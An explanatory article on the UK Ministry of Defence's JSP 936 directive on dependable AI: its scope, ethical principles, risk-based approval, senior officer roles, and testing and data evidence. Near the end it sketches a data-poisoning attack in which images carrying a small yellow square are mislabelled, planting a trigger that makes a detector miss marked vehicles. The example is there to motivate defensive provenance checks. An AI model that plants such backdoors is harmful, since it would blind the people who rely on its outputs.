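# JSP 936, Dependable AI in Defence: the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI assurance

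## What is JSP 936, and which AI does it cover?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the department's policy on how its people develop, buy, approve, test and use AI. JSP stands for Joint Service Publication, a kind of policy document that applies across the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the armed forces. Part 1 of JSP 936, the directive, contains the rules, and Part 2 gives guidance on complying with them. On its website, the MOD describes Part 1 as the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

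All MOD staff must apply JSP 936 in every phase of a system's life, from before the first concept to disposal (para 15). These staff include research scientists, project teams, trials units, policy makers and the people who use the system. A JSP is an instruction to MOD staff, not a law, so it applies to companies mainly through their contracts. MOD teams must require AI suppliers to demonstrate their competence (para 200), and the MOD must have the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI it builds itself (para 198). AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as applying mainly to government.

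### From five principles to a directive

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which set out its plans for AI, and a policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" (ASR), which contained five ethical principles for using it. A government ethics unit helped write the principles, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes. The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of experts from inside and outside defence that the MOD had set up in 2021, also contributed. Each principle is only a sentence long, so a project team could not have worked from them alone.

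Turning them into working rules took about two years. In August 2023 the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which had obtained the panel's papers under freedom of information law, reported in *Military AI* (2023) that the ethical framework and guidelines were still drafts. By then a House of Lords committee was examining AI in weapon systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that the MOD and some panel members gave it evidence. The committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", in December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024 with the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

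The committee's report cannot have prompted the JSP, because officials told the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel in January 2024 that they had already been developing it "over the last year" (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024). By May they had issued it inside the department and were working towards public release of Part 1 (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). Version 1.1, the public text, dates from 13 November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

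Before releasing JSP 936, the MOD replaced direct references to its internal policies with the phrase "extant internal policy". It states that this makes no material difference to the content, but outside readers cannot tell which policies apply at those points, including which one covers how staff report ethical concerns (para 51).

The directive has 209 numbered paragraphs in nine sections, followed by references and a glossary. Section 1 sets the scope. Section 2 divides AI systems into robotic and autonomous systems, which typically move and act physically, and digital systems, which output information. Section 3 covers law, the ethical principles and risk assessment, and Section 4 covers governance. Section 5 covers teams of humans and AI, and Section 6 follows a system from planning through data collection and testing to later modification. Section 7 covers quality, safety and security,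 and Section 8 covers suppliers. Section 9 covers assurance, which means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument for how much confidence a system deserves.

### What the principles demand

Section 3 repeats the five principles word for word from the ASR (para 49) and sets requirements for each. The table gives one compulsory requirement per principle.

| Principle | Meaning | One thing teams must do |
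|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the effects on people, good and bad, over the system's whole life | Identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group (para 52) |
| Responsibility | Humans answer for the system's outcomes and have clearly defined means of control | State, for every agreed context of use, where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable (para 58) |
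| Understanding | The relevant people understand the system and its outputs | Identify the groups that deal with the system and work out how much each needs to understand (para 61) |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Those responsible act early against unexpected or unintended biases and harms | Analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias (para 69) |
| Reliability | The system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Set performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure (para 76) |

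The principles can conflict, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects teams to balance them in almost every project (para 50). It compromises most on understanding. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain, in human terms, how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems" (para 60). Teams must then rely on testing where explanation is not possible. This is reasonable for judging a system as a whole, but it helps less when an operator must decide whether to act on a single output, because the operator can learn from a good test record how often such outputs are right but not whether this one is.

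JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as possible in the context (preface, para 3). Paragraph 40 uses both. Documents and images made with the help of AI must carry a statement saying so. If such a product is high-risk, information on how the AI was developed, used and assured should be available to the person who owns the risk of decisions based on the product. The directive therefore recommends, but does not require, making available the information that would let someone judge what the statement is worth.

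JSP 936 also uses "dependable" in a particular sense. Paragraph 6 ties dependability to how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, which includes the task, the surroundings and the part that humans play. Confidence in the system must therefore match the reliance that people place on it. For example, a program that suggests supply routes may need only modest evidence if a planner checks every route before a convoy leaves. The same program, with the same error rate, needs much stronger evidence if its routes go straight to the vehicles.

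The MOD declines to provide a scale of dependability. The risk owner, the person who accepts the system's risk, must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. Where a fast-changing operating environment leaves considerable uncertainty, risk owners must understand it and tell everyone involved in the operation about the risks. A single scale probably could not serve both a targeting aid and a personnel database. But without one, two risk owners can reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and paragraph 6 offers no common measure for deciding which is wrong.

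### Which AI is in scope

JSP 936 defines AI broadly on purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes AI as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them (para 3). A diagram of typical techniques ranges from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to fuzzy logic and linear regression, a statistical method that predates computers. The MOD calls this overview "deliberately vague and incomplete", saying that trying to make it complete would be futile and might exclude future developments (para 5).

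JSP 936's definition of AI would cover much of the department's software, so paragraph 11 narrows it by purpose. The main test is whether the MOD has developed or bought the item to meet a specific defence need, and staff are to link the answer to existing risk management. JSP 936 also gives some examples, which the MOD labels non-definitive.

In scope are:

- software that detects, recognises and identifies objects in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the kind of software that can help to find targets;
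- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, when command-and-control applications or autonomous systems use it;
- large language models in human resources applications;
- AI in decision support, such as developing courses of action, allocating tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, or planning logistics.

Out of scope are:

- openly available search engines;
- predictive text on commercial phone messaging;
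- common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, where the risk attached to the resulting material is low.

Back-office software that affects people's careers is therefore in scope, alongside weapons. The last item is awkward to apply because the exemption depends on what the tool produces. Using Copilot to draft a notice about the car park is out of scope, but using it to draft advice to a minister may well not be, and somebody has to notice the difference. A footnote makes users of exempt tools responsible for security and for checking the output. Practice elsewhere in the department looks similar. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports a freedom of information reply showing that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If the MOD does not track such use centrally, it has little means of knowing whether staff are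 judging correctly which uses are low-risk.

### Older systems, tailoring and the "aiming point"

The requirements must apply to new work from the earliest point when anyone sees a possible use for AI (para 13). Older AI that is still running, or that a team is adapting to a new purpose, should comply as far as possible. Where it cannot, the team must use what the MOD calls tailoring.

New systems can also use tailoring, which is a managed departure from the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that some AI applications may be unable to comply with some of the requirements (para 17). In such cases, the team must assess the risk created by the departure and manage it along with the project's other risks (para 18). Neither paragraph exempts any requirement from tailoring, so how strict the directive is in a given case depends a good deal on who scrutinises the risk assessment.

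The cover note loosens the requirements further. In it, the MOD describes the JSP as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. In the meantime, the MOD had issued preliminary material internally, including a template for model cards (short documents that record a model's purpose and weaknesses), a framework for managing ethical risk and sets of assurance questions. This approach is candid, and probably sensible for a department with many AI projects already under way. It also means that a "must" in the November 2024 text did not prove that anyone was already meeting that requirement.

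### Why there is no list of forbidden systems

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) publishes no list of acceptable or unacceptable AI systems, so readers cannot learn from JSP 936 whether it permits, for example, a drone that picks its own targets. According to the cover note, there is no list because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and any concept could succeed or fail depending on choices people make at any point in its life. The MOD's standard is "meaningful human control", which it expects to achieve through human involvement suited to the context. It also expects that developers could modify almost any concept, or the wider set of systems around it, to meet that standard, even if this affects how the system performs.

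One objection is that some uses of AI may be wrong however well developers build the system. Someone who thinks no machine should ever select a human being to kill will still object even if the machine is accurate and its chain of accountability is clear. The MOD accepts that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of safe, responsible and ethical delivery, but thinks it much more likely that a concept could pass if its developers follow the JSP.

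This answer is a forecast, and it gives no test for recognising the exception. The directive does say that "AI must not be adopted" where the difficulties of assuring a system present too much risk (para 206), and that teams must halt development or deployment when the ethical risks are unacceptable, until they can manage them (para 91). The law of armed conflict also applies throughout. But these limits apply case by case, and all except the law depend on weighing the risks. Even the human-centricity principle has teams show that good effects outweigh bad ones (para 52). The objector claims that certain acts should not be weighed at all, and risk assessment cannot settle that disagreement.

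The MOD can still commit itself in advance. According to the UK Ministry of Defence minutes of the ethics panel's May 2024 meeting, the Submarine Delivery Agency restated a public commitment to keep human control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. The commitment is about control, so it fits the cover note's reasoning, but in effect it rules out any AI system that would control those weapons without a human, even before anyone has designed one.

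### Part 2 and the two-year review

Part 2 exists, at least in some form, but the public cannot read it. In the cover note, with about seven weeks of the year left, the MOD promised to develop it "over the course of 2024". The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that the panel saw a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which scientists were still refining for inclusion in Part 2. Later evidence comes from the website of a set of AI ethics training cards made with Dstl, the MOD's science laboratory. Its undated page *Supporting Resources* gives Part 2 the title "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and notes that it is not currently available to the general public, though this may change. Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, directs developers to a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2's first appendix.

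Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an undated note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes an AI Practitioner's Handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the MOD body that gives technical guidance on AI. The handbook broadly follows the life of an AI system and supplies templates and checklists to help teams and suppliers work in line with JSP 936. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

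The MOD also undertook to review the JSP at least every two years (preface, para 1). Counted from version 1.1, that period ended in November 2026. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report from October 2025, the department promised that the policy "will also be iterated", but gave no date. The department's reorganisation in the meantime is a reason to revise it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that defence had undergone significant changes since that February. As of early December 2026, version 1.1 is the latest version known to be public. The MOD does not publish every JSP, so it may have carried out a review, or even issued a new text, internally.

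## Who is accountable for an AI system, and who must approve it?

Under the Ministry of Defence's directive, several people answer for each AI system. Someone must be ultimately accountable for every agreed use of the system (para 58), but the operator is not solely responsible. The managers above a project must also identify who answers for each thing that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of a model's training data (paras 56 and 57). Who may approve a system depends on how serious its ethical risks are.

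### From risk assessment to approval

Every project must begin with an ethical risk assessment covering the five principles and the harm the system could do. The team must repeat the assessment when a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed (para 86).

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for September describe a draft toolkit for Part 2 that splits this assessment into two stages. In the first stage, the team identifies the benefits, the ethical risks and possible mitigations, using a five-question template, question sheets on the principles and a library of use cases. Developers can use the library to see which mitigations earlier projects chose, according to the training page *The UK's AI Principles*. In the second stage, teams whose risks score medium or higher should bring in experts and people with a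 stake in the system. Another page on the same site, *Principles into Practice*, mentions one-page cards on how to approach these people.

Each use case must have an overall rating, which teams should work out from both the impact and the likelihood of the risk (para 88). The rating determines who approves the system.

| Rating | Where approval lies |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |
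| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example through the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary (2PUS), one of the MOD's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |

An "organisation" here is one of the main bodies within defence, such as the Army. JSP 936 calls it a Top Level Budget (TLB), and later MOD reports call it a component organisation.

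A project may have to go to the central committees or even to ministers because of its ethical risk, although it is well below the MOD's separate referral thresholds for things like financial risk (para 88). If the ethical risk is rated major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement to that reasoning (para 28).

Part 1 contains no criteria for the five ratings, so outsiders cannot check where moderate ends and major begins. The boundary matters because a system rated moderate or lower does not need approval from anyone outside the organisation.

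### How controls change the rating

The level of approval should depend on the residual risk, which is how severe the risk is with the controls in place and working as intended (para 88). The MOD prefers this to the inherent risk, which ignores the controls, and to the target risk, which is the level a project hopes to reach.

Suppose a defence organisation wants a large language model to sift applications for civilian jobs. JSP 936 covers such a system (para 11), and the MOD gives human resources software as an example of AI that needs additional governance because it directly affects people (para 96). Suppose also that 400 of the 2,000 applicants are suitable, but the model wrongly rejects 60 of those 400, mostly women who took time out to raise children. The MOD counts such discrimination as a harm (para 68). Without controls, the organisation might reasonably rate the risk as major, which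 would call for defence-wide oversight.

The organisation then adds a control by having a recruiter read every application that the model rejects. It expects the recruiters to catch 54 of the 60 errors, leaving six. A wrongful rejection is as bad as before for each of those six people, but it is now much less likely, so the residual rating might fall to moderate. If it does, the organisation can itself approve the system, and the recommendation to record why it chose AI no longer applies.

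Suppose the recruiters are busy and usually accept the model's output. They catch ten errors, and 50 suitable applicants are still rejected. The risk is close to what it was without the control, but the rating on file is still moderate. Neither the project's scope nor the model's outputs have changed, so paragraph 86 does not clearly require a new assessment. Teams must manage risk throughout a system's life (para 92) and monitor the AI's performance (para 180), but a team that monitored only the model would not notice that the recruiters were missing its errors. To find this out, someone would have to reread a sample of the rejected applications.

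There is still a good case for using residual risk. If approval depended on inherent risk, senior officials would spend much of their time on systems that sound dangerous but have good controls, and a team could not earn a simpler approval by making its system safer. But an organisation's own forecast of how well its controls will work helps decide whether anyone outside examines that forecast. A cautious organisation could ask for central oversight until it had evidence that the controls worked. Paragraph 88 allows this because basing the level of approval on residual risk is a "should", not a "must".

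### Weapons, contentious uses and the duty to halt

AI in kinetic effects (the use of physical force) and AI in novel and contentious applications merit "special attention" under MOD policy (para 89). Where "the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", projects must refer these applications to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which sets AI policy, and notify the Defence AI Centre (para 90).

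It is unclear whether that condition applies to weapons. If it does, a team that rates its targeting aid as moderate, after allowing for controls, does not have to refer it to the DAU. Otherwise, every use of AI in a weapon goes to the DAU whatever its rating. Even then, the DAU would not become the approver, because the approval table has no separate row for weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* says only that novel, higher-risk or contentious applications "may" require consideration or sign-off at very senior levels.

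In May 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence asked its ethics panel how to balance speed against assurance when it buys AI to meet an urgent military requirement. The JSP 936 text it released six months later contains no separate approval route for such cases.

Even after approval, teams must safely halt development or deployment if significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present (para 91). If an operational system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

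In the recruitment case, the organisation might discover that the model rejects applicants from one ethnic group at twice the rate of equally qualified applicants from others. Harm is already occurring, but paragraph 91 does not specify who decides whether it is severe or who has the authority to order a halt. This gap is more worrying for systems used on operations, where the people who first notice a fault may also depend on the system.

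### What the Responsible AI Senior Officer does

Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO (para 100). The RAISO must ensure that all AI projects within their remit have appropriate assurance, which includes setting a culture in which everyone can develop and use AI responsibly (para 101). The RAISO must also create roles with clear responsibilities (para 103). When a project trades ethical risks against military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages the resulting risks (para 93).

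RAISOs do not test or certify systems. In *Laying the Groundwork*, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Most risks stay at the local level, and the senior responsible owner, who leads the project, escalates the more significant ones. In the recruitment case, the RAISO would be accountable for the organisation having a sound process for checking such tools, and the project's leaders for putting this tool through it. Practice differs slightly at the SSRO, a small regulator of defence contracts, where a working group reviews the risks of the organisation's AI use and the RAISO gives expert guidance on ethics.

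A RAISO also needs to know which projects exist. Every AI project must identify its organisation's RAISO, but its senior responsible owner must tell the RAISO about the project only if it is "medium or high risk" (para 104). The approval table uses neither term. Both may come from the draft toolkit, since the Ministry of Defence minutes of September 2024 refer to medium, high and very high risks.

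The natural reading is that "medium" means "moderate" and that higher ratings count too, so the owner of the recruitment tool would have to inform the RAISO. If "medium" means "major", the owner would not have to, and the RAISO might never hear of a system the organisation was approving on its own authority. The MOD could make this clear by using the same five ratings throughout.

Once a year, each organisation's executive board must give 2PUS a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence (para 99). JSP 936 does not require anyone to publish these statements.

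When a system is handed over, for example from its development team to the people who will operate it, the current RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the system (para 102). The risk can change because the receiving organisation may not have the same controls. If a second organisation took over the recruitment tool but had half as many recruiters, the original moderate rating would be a poor guide to its risk. The UK Ministry of Defence expects more of these transfers and reports that the organisations involved are setting up formal groups to coordinate them.

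Large projects, projects with significant ethical risk and teams that regularly produce AI should have at least an Ethics Manager and a mechanism for independent ethics assurance (para 105). A safety or quality manager may also serve as the Ethics Manager if they can show enough competence and independence (para 106). The MOD only recommends independent assurance, although it is probably the best protection against a team that is too optimistic about its own controls.

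### AI shared between allies

The MOD applies a stricter rule to AI it receives from other countries than to AI it shares with them. When the UK uses foreign AI or related data, the RAISO must be satisfied, through delegates if necessary, that the AI or data meets the ASR policy, and there must be a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance (para 113). This applies even if the UK will train the AI further. When the UK shares its own AI or data with a coalition partner, or exports it, the RAISO "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that its use would be in line with the ASR (para 112).

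The difference is partly practical, because the MOD can examine a system before using it but cannot supervise another country's army. It can still decline to share, however, and paragraph 112 does not set out what should happen if the RAISO has doubts.

Both rules are relevant to recent agreements. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a partnership in August 2026 that gives the UK access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Paragraph 113 covers that data, so a RAISO must be satisfied with it. In return, the UK will help Ukraine research and develop military technology, and any AI the UK hands over would fall under the weaker rule. In September, Burnham announced a further partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States, whose technology the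 UK already relies on.

Allies can share an AI system's outputs without sharing its software, and the MOD counts those outputs as shared AI (para 111). In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the US decision to put the Grok chatbot on its military networks might affect joint operations. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, replied that how the US manages technology in its own systems is a matter for the US, while AI deployed in UK defence must pass assurance checks under JSP 936. His reply does not address outputs. A British planner could receive an American intelligence summary written with Grok's help even if the UK had deployed no AI. On a plain reading of paragraphs 111 and 113, a RAISO would still have to be satisfied that the summary met UK policy, but it is hard to see how they could check.

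### The first year, by the MOD's own account

On 3 October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a self-assessment that summarises what its own RAISOs reported. It lists RAISOs in 17 bodies, from the armed services to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. A year earlier the department had told its ethics panel that it had appointed 18, and it does not explain the difference.

Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The UK Ministry of Defence identifies a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge across all the RAISOs' statements. Some technical experts were supporting the RAISO on top of their main jobs, and the RAISOs made a case for dedicated teams, especially in larger organisations. The shortage weakens the approval route because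 a residual rating depends on the judgement of the people who assess the controls.

The department also concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but it publishes no figures to test this. The report omits how many AI systems were in use, how many received each rating and how many projects were halted, so readers cannot tell whether any system went to ministers that year. The closing summary mentions "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them.

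Secrecy may justify withholding details of particular systems, but it is a weaker reason for withholding totals. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Congress's audit office, gives a total of 378 AI use cases reported across the US defence department as of February 2026.

As of early December 2026, no second edition of the RAISO report is known to be public. Organisations may still have sent their 2026 statements to 2PUS, because they must submit them whether or not the report is published. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 officials were considering "governance clarity" as a possible focus for an updated policy. The public version of JSP 936 still lists the posts and committees of November 2024, despite the 2025 reorganisation.

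## What evidence must a project produce?

The people who approve an AI system and own its risk can judge it only from the evidence its project team gives them. Most of the rules on that evidence are in Section 6 of JSP 936 (paras 132 to 181). The Ministry of Defence lets teams choose their development process, because one that suits a digital system may not suit a robot (para 134). But it warns that design flaws can build up under DevOps, a popular way of releasing software continually, because developers are already coding the next release while they test the last one (para 132).

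In a hypothetical example, the Army wants software that marks vehicles in video from a drone flying ahead of a patrol, so that an analyst can warn the patrol about armoured vehicles. The worst error is a dangerous miss, in which the software fails to mark an armoured vehicle that is in view and close enough to attack the patrol.

### Planning, hazards and the division of work

The team's planning documents must include steps for meeting the ethical principles throughout the system's life (para 137). The MOD also lists typical aims for a plan, such as deciding how to monitor performance in service and how to control changes (para 135).

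The team must then analyse the hazards that using AI introduces (para 141) and pass any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the wider system (para 142). One hazard of the detector is the dangerous miss. Another is that the analyst, after weeks of accurate marks, stops looking at the rest of the picture. More accurate software could make the second hazard worse by giving the analyst even less reason to look.

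The severity of these hazards depends on how the team divides functions between people and AI. The team must analyse this division in every mode and at every level of autonomy (para 125). One purpose is to ensure there is no "accountability gap", so that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them.

If the detector sends the analyst only the frames in which it has marked something, the analyst can reject a false alarm but cannot catch a miss, because they never see the frame. If the Army then blamed the analyst for a missed tank, it would be holding them responsible for something they could not control. The team could instead send the full video with the marks on it, which takes more of the analyst's time, or keep the filter and make a named person accountable for accepting its miss rate.

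### Tracing a requirement that no one wrote as code

Software engineers traditionally trace each requirement down to the code and back (para 138). A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe how. For example, "warn the pilot below 500 feet" leads to a low-level requirement to compare the altitude with 500, and then to the line of code that does so.

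No line of code implements the requirement "Mark every armoured vehicle". The detector learns the task by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights as it processes labelled images, and engineers cannot identify which weights represent "tank". The MOD acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the trace at the low-level requirements (para 139). Even if the training code were flawless, the model could miss tanks because the training images contained hardly any.

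If a team cannot break a learned behaviour down into low-level requirements, it must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement (para 144). The data requirements then serve partly as a design specification. For the detector, they might specify armoured vehicles seen from every side and from heights of 100 to 400 metres, with a fifth of the vehicles partly hidden. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed (para 145).

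This is a sensible but weaker substitute. By checking the images against the description, an inspector can confirm that the model had the chance to learn the right thing, but only testing can provide evidence that it did.

### Where the system is supposed to work

The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions developers design an AI system to work in. The *approved* ODD is narrower, because it covers only the environment in which the team has demonstrated acceptable performance (para 177). The detector's approved ODD might be daylight, summer countryside, heights of 100 to 400 metres and one model of camera. The system can still make mistakes within its approved ODD, and nobody can expect it to be reliable outside it (para 74).

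| Conditions | What the team must demonstrate | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Performance across the whole domain (para 170) | It finds vehicles on roads, in fields and in villages |
| At the edges | Performance at the boundaries and in realistic edge cases (para 170) | It finds a tank at dusk, half hidden by a barn |
| Beyond the ODD | Safe behaviour (para 171) | In fog, it warns the analyst that it cannot see |

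The detector must fail safely in fog, even though it isn't required to find vehicles there. Leaving the screen unmarked would be unsafe, because the analyst couldn't tell whether the road was empty or fog was blocking the camera's view.

Assurance must also cover the ways a system may reasonably be expected to leave its ODD, which in defence can include enemy action (para 209). The team must think carefully about how the system should fail in such cases. It might "fail safe", for instance by handing the task back to the analyst, or "fail operational", by continuing to work despite the fault.

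When the MOD buys a civilian robotic system containing AI, the team must identify the "military delta", the difference between civilian and military conditions, and test for any loss of performance (para 36). For example, a drone that counts cars for a supermarket has probably never had to detect a driver who was trying to hide from it.

### Data and model records

Teams must keep three sets of data separate (para 158). The model learns from the training data. Developers use the test data to decide when the model has learned enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the trained model (para 156). The third set is necessary because developers who keep adjusting a model until it scores well on the test data may end up fitting it to that particular data.

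Splitting the frames of one flight among the three sets would technically comply with this rule but defeat its purpose, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The MOD therefore recommends collecting verification data separately where possible (para 160). For the detector, that could mean filming different vehicles in a different place.

Data should also have four properties (para 157):

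- **Relevant:** it suits the intended behaviour in the ODD. Photographs of tanks from the roadside are of little use to a drone.
- **Complete:** it covers the range of inputs that the system could meet, such as muddy vehicles as well as clean ones.
- **Balanced:** it contains enough examples of rare things for the model to learn them. If only one vehicle in 10,000 is a tank, a model that calls every vehicle a car is right 99.99% of the time.
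- **Accurate:** it reflects the real application, with images from the same kind of sensor and correct labels.

Completeness and balance can conflict. Adding extra images of tanks helps the model to recognise them, but it may also make the model more likely to mistake other vehicles for tanks. The team would therefore need some data with a realistic mix of vehicles to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Computer-generated images pose a different problem, because AI can rely on features that people do not notice (para 163). The model might learn to recognise a quirk of the graphics software, even if the artificial tank looks perfect to a person.

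Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge the risk of using it, which should include its assumptions and known weaknesses (para 165). Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have this information (para 166).

### How many tests are enough?

Verification shows that the AI meets its requirements, and validation shows that it meets the user's needs (para 169). A detector could pass verification but fail validation if analysts also needed to know which way a tank was heading and the requirements didn't include that.

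The MOD sets no threshold for either, so these figures are only illustrative. The verification team tests the detector on 300 independent cases, each with an armoured vehicle close to the patrol, and the detector misses none. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

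One miss in 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A team that still wanted a bound of 1% would need about 470 cases in total, with no other misses.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the detector will meet. Three hundred frames of the same tank are closer to one case than to 300. Testing on 3,000 tanks in open fields would give an impressive bound, but it would be a poor guide to the detector's performance in a village, which is why the MOD recommends measuring how much of the ODD the tests cover (para 173). The bound also covers only the software. The analyst might catch some of the software's misses, or might overlook tanks they would have spotted without it, so the team needs to test the analyst and software together. Users must in any case take part in testing, including after retraining (para 122).

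### Into service, and into the snow

If the team tested the detector on a different system from the one the Army will use, it must analyse and mitigate the differences (para 175). For instance, a smaller computer on the drone might process fewer frames per second.

Once the detector is in service, the Army must monitor the surroundings as well as the AI's performance, to check that the system is still inside its ODD (para 179). The first snowfall takes the detector outside its ODD without any change to the software. Anyone can see the snow, but performance figures might be slow to show the problem, because on operations nobody has a list of the vehicles that the detector missed.

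After retraining the detector on winter images, the team must test the old behaviour as well as the new (para 172). Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The detector might now find white tanks in snow but miss green ones in grass. The earlier clean result applies only to the earlier model, so the team has to run the summer cases again. If developers use any failed cases to adjust the model, those cases become test data, and the verification team needs new ones.

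The team also needs separate evidence for snow before adding it to the approved ODD. Suppose the new model passes 3,000 summer cases and 300 snow cases without a dangerous miss. The snow cases alone give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of dangerous misses, which is above the 0.1% target, so the team has met its target only for summer. Pooling all 3,300 cases gives a bound of about 0.09%, but that figure doesn't apply to a winter patrol, which meets only snow. The team could collect more winter cases, or ask the risk owner to accept the weaker evidence with an extra control, such as a second analyst.

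The team must also re-examine how humans control the system and who is accountable, because the context of use has changed (para 58). It might be simpler to keep the old model for summer and use the new one only in snow, but someone would then have to decide when to switch during a thaw.

### Comparing AI with what it replaces

If the existing performance target is acceptable, a team may be able to show that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to the person or system it replaces, instead of justifying the target from scratch (para 77). In the Ministry of Defence's example of route planning, the risk of failure should be no greater than when humans planned the routes (para 208).

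There is a good argument for this. Analysts get tired and miss things, and refusing to use a detector until it is nearly perfect could leave patrols with something worse. But "globally" means overall, and an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. These invented results are for 1,000 armoured vehicles:

| | Misses in the open (900 vehicles) | Misses under netting (100 vehicles) | Total misses |
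|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analysts alone | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Detector | 2 | 15 | 17 |

The detector is better overall, but it misses almost four times as many netted vehicles as the analysts do. If the enemy discovers this and covers all 1,000 vehicles with netting, the detector would miss 150 and the analysts 40 at the same rates. The overall comparison therefore holds only for a particular mix of conditions, which the enemy can change. Drones running the same model are also likely to miss the same vehicle, while one analyst may notice what another overlooks.

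The comparison also needs a sound baseline. The Army may never have measured how often its analysts miss vehicles, or their record may be too poor to serve as a standard. Teams must consider whether existing targets are still acceptable (para 76).

### When a team cannot get the evidence

The MOD calls the risk associated with the assurance process itself "assurance risk" (para 206). Its typical causes include imprecise requirements, excessive complexity and adaptive behaviour. A system may work well even though its team has no adequate way to show that it does. For example, the detector's true miss rate in snow might be 0.01%, but if the team can find only 300 suitable cases, it cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low.

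Adaptive behaviour makes this harder. If a detector retrained itself every night, the previous day's test results would no longer be enough to show how well it worked, because the model would have changed.

JSP 936 forbids adopting AI where these difficulties present too much risk (para 206). This is one of its firmest rules, but the MOD does not define how much risk is too much. The team can sometimes reduce the problem by narrowing the ODD, stopping the system from learning in service or giving more of the work to people. If these measures are not enough, a good average test score does not justify going ahead.

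### Security and suppliers

The team must analyse ordinary security risks and how an enemy could interfere with the AI, including through its training data (para 197). In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts that data. For example, someone might add pictures of trucks with a small yellow square on the roof to a public image collection and label them as empty road. A detector trained on these pictures could pass every verification test, because no test image contained a yellow square, and then miss any vehicle that had one.

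Testing alone is therefore a poor defence. Teams must also assure and document the provenance of all data used for training and testing, including data from the MOD itself (para 202).

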